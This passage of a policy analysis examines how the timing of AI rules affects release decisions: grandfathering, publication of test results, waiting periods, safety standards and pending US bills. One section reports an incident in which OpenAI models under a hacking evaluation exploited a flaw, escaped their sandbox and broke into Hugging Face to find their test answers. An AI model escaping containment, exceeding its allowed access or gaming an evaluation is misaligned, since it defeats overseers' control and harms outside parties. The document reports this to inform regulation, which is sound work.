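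Starting the duties and the penalties together would remove the reason to wait, but also the practice year before penalties begin. Regulators may need that year as much as companies do; the EU's code of practice, for example, came out late. Lawmakers could keep the practice year and still discourage delay by having the eventual fine grow from the first day of the breach. At a hypothetical rate of €10,000 a day, a 231-day breach would cost about €2.3 million. They would have to set the rate in advance, since courts generally refuse to impose a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the breach.

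### Whether to protect companies that relied on the old rules

Legal scholars disagree about whether exemptions for past conduct are justified. Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments usually should not shield companies from legal changes. Companies already bear the risk that demand will fall or a competitor will appear, and they can insure or diversify against many such risks. If they expect relief whenever the law changes, they will invest too much in things the law is likely to restrict.

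Steven Shavell argued for exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008). Someone who has complied with the old rule often has to pay more to meet a new one than someone starting from scratch, and the extra benefit may not be worth that cost.

An invented example shows how Shavell's and Kaplow's arguments differ. Suppose that recording the sources of training data costs a developer $1 million during training and $5 million afterwards, and that the records are worth $3 million to the public. Once a model exists without records, requiring them wastes $2 million, so Shavell's argument supports an exemption. But the developer may have anticipated the rule during training. If it expects no exemption, it will keep records from the start whenever it puts the chance of the rule above one in five, because a 20 percent chance of paying $5 million has an expected cost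 of $1 million. If it expects an exemption, it has no reason to keep them. As Kaplow's argument implies, the expected exemption then leads developers to train models without records, and the high cost of adding them later seems to justify the exemption.

In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz criticised the generous exemption for existing plants under New Source Review, the power-plant permit program described earlier. They favoured much more limited relief.

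There is less to dispute for frontier models than there was for power plants. Most of the new duties involve reports, tests and security, which cost about the same for an old model as for a new one, so Shavell's argument gives little support for exempting old models from them. The argument is strongest for work that a developer can do cheaply only during training, and the Commission's guidelines already excuse developers of older models from retraining them or recovering some lost records. A narrow exemption for those tasks, limited to models trained before the rule was foreseeable, would address most of both arguments. Software that screens job applicants is more like a power plant, because companies may use it for many years. The EU's open-ended exemption for such systems is therefore harder to defend than its two-year exemption for models.

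### Making test results part of the release

A rule can make publication a condition of release, so that a developer can't launch first and publish later. SB 53 already does this for transparency reports, and a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would do the same. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require developers to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover risk assessments of the model and any outside involvement in them.

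In Dye's theory, a developer benefits from silence because outsiders can't tell a bad result from a missing one. A publication rule removes most of that benefit. But it doesn't make the tests longer or better, and a fixed launch date could still limit them to a week. A developer can also publish very little, or describe a new model as an update.

Redactions also leave room for evasion. 林 (2026) explains in *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* that SB 53 lets companies remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so investigators can still ask for it.

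Rules could also require developers to report more dates, which would take little extra work. The contents that the Future of Privacy Forum lists include the release date, but not the day outside testers received the model or the day each test finished. With those two dates, a reader could see whether testers had three days or three months. If developers also reported when managers chose the launch day, a reader could see whether they chose it before the results came in. Companies might respond by setting "provisional" launch days, but a false statement about a date is easier to disprove than a vague claim of thorough testing.

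Counting previews as releases would also stop developers from selling a model to selected customers for months before they have to report on it. But if a rule exempts models released early, a model could then qualify with a single early customer. Lawmakers can avoid this by starting duties with the first outside customer but exempting only models that have been on general sale. Developers might then present customers as evaluators, whom SB 53's definition of deployment leaves out. Limiting how much real work evaluators may do with the model would make that harder.

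Both designs still schedule testing shortly before launch. Continuous access would let outside evaluators follow a model throughout its development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, describes outside teams that have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that are free to publish what they find. A developer with such a team could not easily launch just before a bad result, because people outside its control would know the result was coming.

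Letting evaluators publish freely matters more than placing them inside the company, because an evaluator who needs the company's consent to publish can warn managers but can't change what the public believes. Evaluators who work beside a development team for years may also come to share its priorities, and each extra person with access adds to the risk that secrets or weights will leak. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A coalition of advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits in a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published the same month. No results yet show whether embedded evaluators change release decisions.

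### Duties that start before release

If a duty begins when a company trains a model or starts using it internally, it applies regardless of the launch date. The main argument for such duties in 2026 came from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which was unrelated to a launch.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside.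 They moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and protect those models with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

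The existing law already covers unreleased models in some ways. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that a developer's safety framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and 林 adds that large developers must assess the risks of their own internal use. Continuous monitoring would be a new requirement. 林 says the hardest part to write is what counts as a warning sign, who judges it and when the company has to act. If the company makes all three decisions, it could technically comply by setting the threshold for a warning sign too high.

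The main objection is cost. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones, though he accepted that the safeguards may also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The objection is much weaker if California applies the new duties only to the large developers that already have the heaviest duties under SB 53, but not if the state extends them to all developers.

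The amendment also matters outside California. According to 林, OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which several states adopt similar rules until these work like a national standard. Ziosi also expects California's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere. Anthropic has put more weight on transparency and flexibility, and wants to avoid a rule that becomes a fixed list of technical measures.

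EU law may already cover some models that companies use only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is outside the AI Act because they keep it in-house. The question matters in practice because OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's guidelines support part of the argument, because they count some internal use as supply. A model that writes code for a company's public products might qualify, but the case is harder to make for a model used only for experiments.

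Duties that apply before release also have cut-offs that developers can avoid. If a rule covers training runs that start after 1 January, a developer can start one in December, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a December launch. If a rule applies above 10^26 computing operations, a developer has a reason to stop training just short of that. Regulators could check the start date and the amount of computing against records from the data centres that supply the chips, but only if they have the power to demand those records.

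### Minimum standards and waiting periods

None of these designs stops a developer from cutting work short because a rival is about to launch. Qi uses the preemption game described earlier to compare several policies that might prevent this. In that game, a leader with 60 percent of the market launches at time 0.72 with quality of 0.51, while a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40 and reach 0.91.

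A minimum standard works because neither firm can gain an advantage by releasing a worse product. Suppose the regulator requires a quality of 0.75, which the firms reach at time 1.39. Both launch at that point, split the market and earn 0.33 each, compared with 0.29 in the unregulated race. A firm that waited longer would earn only 0.29, so neither wants to wait. The standard raises both product quality and earnings, which may be one reason a developer would ask for stricter rules that also bind its rivals.

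At the level of public harm Qi assumes, the best standard is about 0.93, slightly higher than a lone firm would choose. Any standard between 0.51 and 0.93 helps, but above 0.93 the loss from further delay outweighs the reduction in harm. The right level is hard to find because it depends on how much harm a poor model does. Qi also notes that the EU has struggled to write precise technical standards, and that a vague standard may work like a simple delay.

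The result also depends on Qi's assumption that better models are safer. For dangers such as hacking skill, a regulator would have to set the standard for safeguards rather than general quality. Developers could respond by tuning a model until it just passes, or by launching first in a country without the standard.

Qi argues that a fixed waiting period would make models worse. A developer would have to declare a model finished and then wait before releasing it, with no further changes allowed. In Qi's example, the wait is 0.3, and the leader stops development at 0.42 instead of 0.72 so that it can still launch at 0.72. The quality of the released model would then fall from 0.51 to 0.34.

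The fall depends on freezing the model during the review. If the developer could keep working, it could declare at 0.42, launch at 0.72 and still reach 0.51. Qi acknowledges that delays could help without a freeze, and expects quality to rise because firms would declare at 0.72 and keep improving the model until 1.02. But nothing in the game makes them wait until 0.72 to declare, so they would declare 0.3 earlier and the rule would change nothing.

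Even with a freeze, Qi's equations don't produce the fall in quality to 0.34. The wait delays income equally for the leader and the follower, so it reduces both incomes by 3 percent and doesn't change when the firms choose to declare. A firm that declared at 0.42 would earn 0.19, but it would earn 0.28 if it let its rival go first, so neither firm would want to lead that early. The firms would declare at 0.72 as before and launch at 1.02. Quality falls to 0.34 only if something outside the game also fixes the launch at 0.72, such as a share sale, a trade show or a rival that the rule doesn't cover.

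| Rule | Leader declares the model finished | Leader launches | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | No declaration | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, model frozen, launch date free | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, model frozen, launch date fixed at 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Wait of 0.3, model not frozen, early declaration allowed | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, model not frozen, declaration still at 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.64 |

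Qi's warning is still relevant to developers with a fixed launch date, as OpenAI seems to have had for GPT-4o. They might submit an unfinished model just to start the review clock. A regulator could discourage this by starting the clock only once a model meets a minimum standard, and by allowing changes to safeguards during the review. A change to the underlying model would restart the tests it affects.

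A waiting period can also be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to repair software and evaluators time to find weaknesses. Qi's game doesn't include these benefits, since nobody in it uses the time. Developers lose revenue while they wait, and a 30-day wait for everyone costs a developer as much for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Qi suggests China's filing system as a real example of a waiting period but has no data on whether it lowers quality there.

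Charging developers for the harm they cause helps less than a standard, because the firms then care about harm but still want to be first. In Qi's example where the leader gets a 70 percent share, a charge equal to the public harm moves the launch from 0.38 to 0.78 and closes 54 percent of the gap between the unregulated outcome and the best one.

### Letting rivals agree to wait

Developers could also agree among themselves not to rush. In the 70 percent example, a binding promise by both firms to wait until time 2.40 scores 0.702 on Qi's measure of social welfare, almost as high as the best standard's 0.705. Without any rule or promise, the score is −0.587. The promise has to be credible, because each firm would gain by launching just before the other.

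Antitrust law is also meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. According to Constantin, Amodei has therefore asked the US government either to mediate safety talks between developers or to give narrow permission for them. The Office of Congressman Whitesides says that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

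A bipartisan bill from the same month, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would partly address this by letting developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). It includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour and would let the attorney general seek an injunction against abuse. However, the announcement doesn't mention permission for developers to agree on when to launch, which is very different from sharing news of an attack.

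If an antitrust waiver let companies agree on launch dates, they could use safety talks to divide up the calendar, keep old models on sale for longer or set terms that a newcomer can't meet. In Zhang and colleagues' game, buyers already get fewer releases than would be best for them, so further delay by a cartel would make things worse unless it prevented real harm. A safer waiver would cover shared tests and safeguards, require officials to attend the talks, make any agreement public and let each company pick its own date once it had met the agreed conditions.

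Companies outside the agreement, including foreign developers and those that publish weights, could still launch. Signatories could cheat by advancing in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's progress quickly, so a waiver would probably work better if evaluators had continuous access. Whitesides' bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how much AI systems develop their successors on their own, which could give officials some of the information they would need to notice a breach.

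### Three bills in Congress

Three US bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, combine several of these designs. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

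The table's details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. "Not given" means the point does not appear in the accounts named here.

| Bill | What triggers the duties | Transition | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Training beyond 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Not given | Emergency order, with a hearing and court review |
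| MONITOR | Release, which needs prior approval | Not given | Refusing approval; blocking a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI | Internal or external deployment | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Emergency halt; blocking a release |

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version required transparency and incident reports from anyone who trained a model past the threshold. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to produce a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Using spending as well as revenue covers a well-funded laboratory before it has many customers. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do little to stop a developer from cutting tests short when a rival is about to launch.

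The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is more relevant to timing. Because it could be used to stop any model, old or new, it makes launching before a rule takes effect less valuable. Under the July version, a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order, then go to court, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. The July text also made this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out improvised measures on those grounds, though officials might still have cited a different reason, as they could for the export controls that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

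The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before release, with independent organisations checking the models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal similarly proposed making testing by the Department of Energy a condition of deployment, with daily fines for violators (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Requiring approval stops a developer from launching before a bad result arrives. However, developers may then race to apply, since the first to apply could get the first answer. Reviewers could reduce that advantage by holding models to the same standard without promising to review them in order of arrival.

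The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Republican Celeste Maloy, one of its sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which is close to Qi's preferred policy. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which resembles Qi's charge for harm. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow.

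Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait for most of these duties the bill's biggest problem. A typical frontier model stays on sale for 16 months, so one launched on the day the bill passed would usually be off the market before the duties began. The wait could also produce the strongest rush to release early of any AI rule so far. If review delays a $100 million model by 30 days, the developer loses about $25 million. With the costs assumed in the earlier deadline example, the developer would save money by bringing forward any release due within 50 days after the duties began. That window would grow to 100 days if 18 months' notice cut the cost of rescheduling to the level in the earlier example of a developer that plans a year ahead.

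Two features of the bill would reduce that rush. Officials could halt a hurried model from the start, and evaluators who already knew a model would need less time at the end. If they took only five days, the loss would be about $5 million and the 50-day limit would fall to about 22 days. Congress could lower that limit further by giving evaluators access well before officials gain the power to delay a release, so that compulsory review would add very little delay when it began.

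### The designs against the three triggers

The effects in the table are judgements based on the models and cases above, because nobody has yet tested most of these designs on AI developers.

| Design | New rules | Safety evaluations | Rivals' launches | Likely evasion or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption cut-off on the announcement date | Large reduction | None | None | Launching on rumours of a rule |
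| Exemption of a few months | Large reduction | None | None | Lobbying for an extension |
| Duties tied to continued supply | Large reduction | Small reduction | None | Copies of weights on other companies' servers |
| Penalties that build up from the first day | Less late paperwork | Fewer late reports | None | Thin documents published on time |
| Results published at release | None | Moderate reduction | Small reduction | Redactions; calling a new model an update |
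| Previews counted as releases | Closes a gap, but can help a firm qualify for an exemption | Moderate reduction | Small reduction | Calling customers evaluators |
| Continuous evaluator access | Smaller rush before compulsory review | Large reduction | Helps rivals trust an agreement | Limits on what evaluators can see or publish |
| Duties from training or internal use | Moves the cut-off to an earlier stage | Moderate reduction | Small reduction | Starting training early; stopping below the threshold |
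| Minimum safety standard | Can cause a rush before it starts | Large reduction | Large reduction | Tuning to the test; launching abroad first |
| Fixed waiting period | Can cause a rush before it starts | Gives testers time | Little change; can lower quality if the launch date is fixed | Submitting an unfinished model |
| Antitrust waiver for safety agreements | None | Small reduction | Large reduction if companies keep their promises | Collusion; companies that don't sign |
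| Power to withdraw any model at any time | Moderate reduction | Moderate reduction | None | Arbitrary use; rivals reporting each other's flaws |
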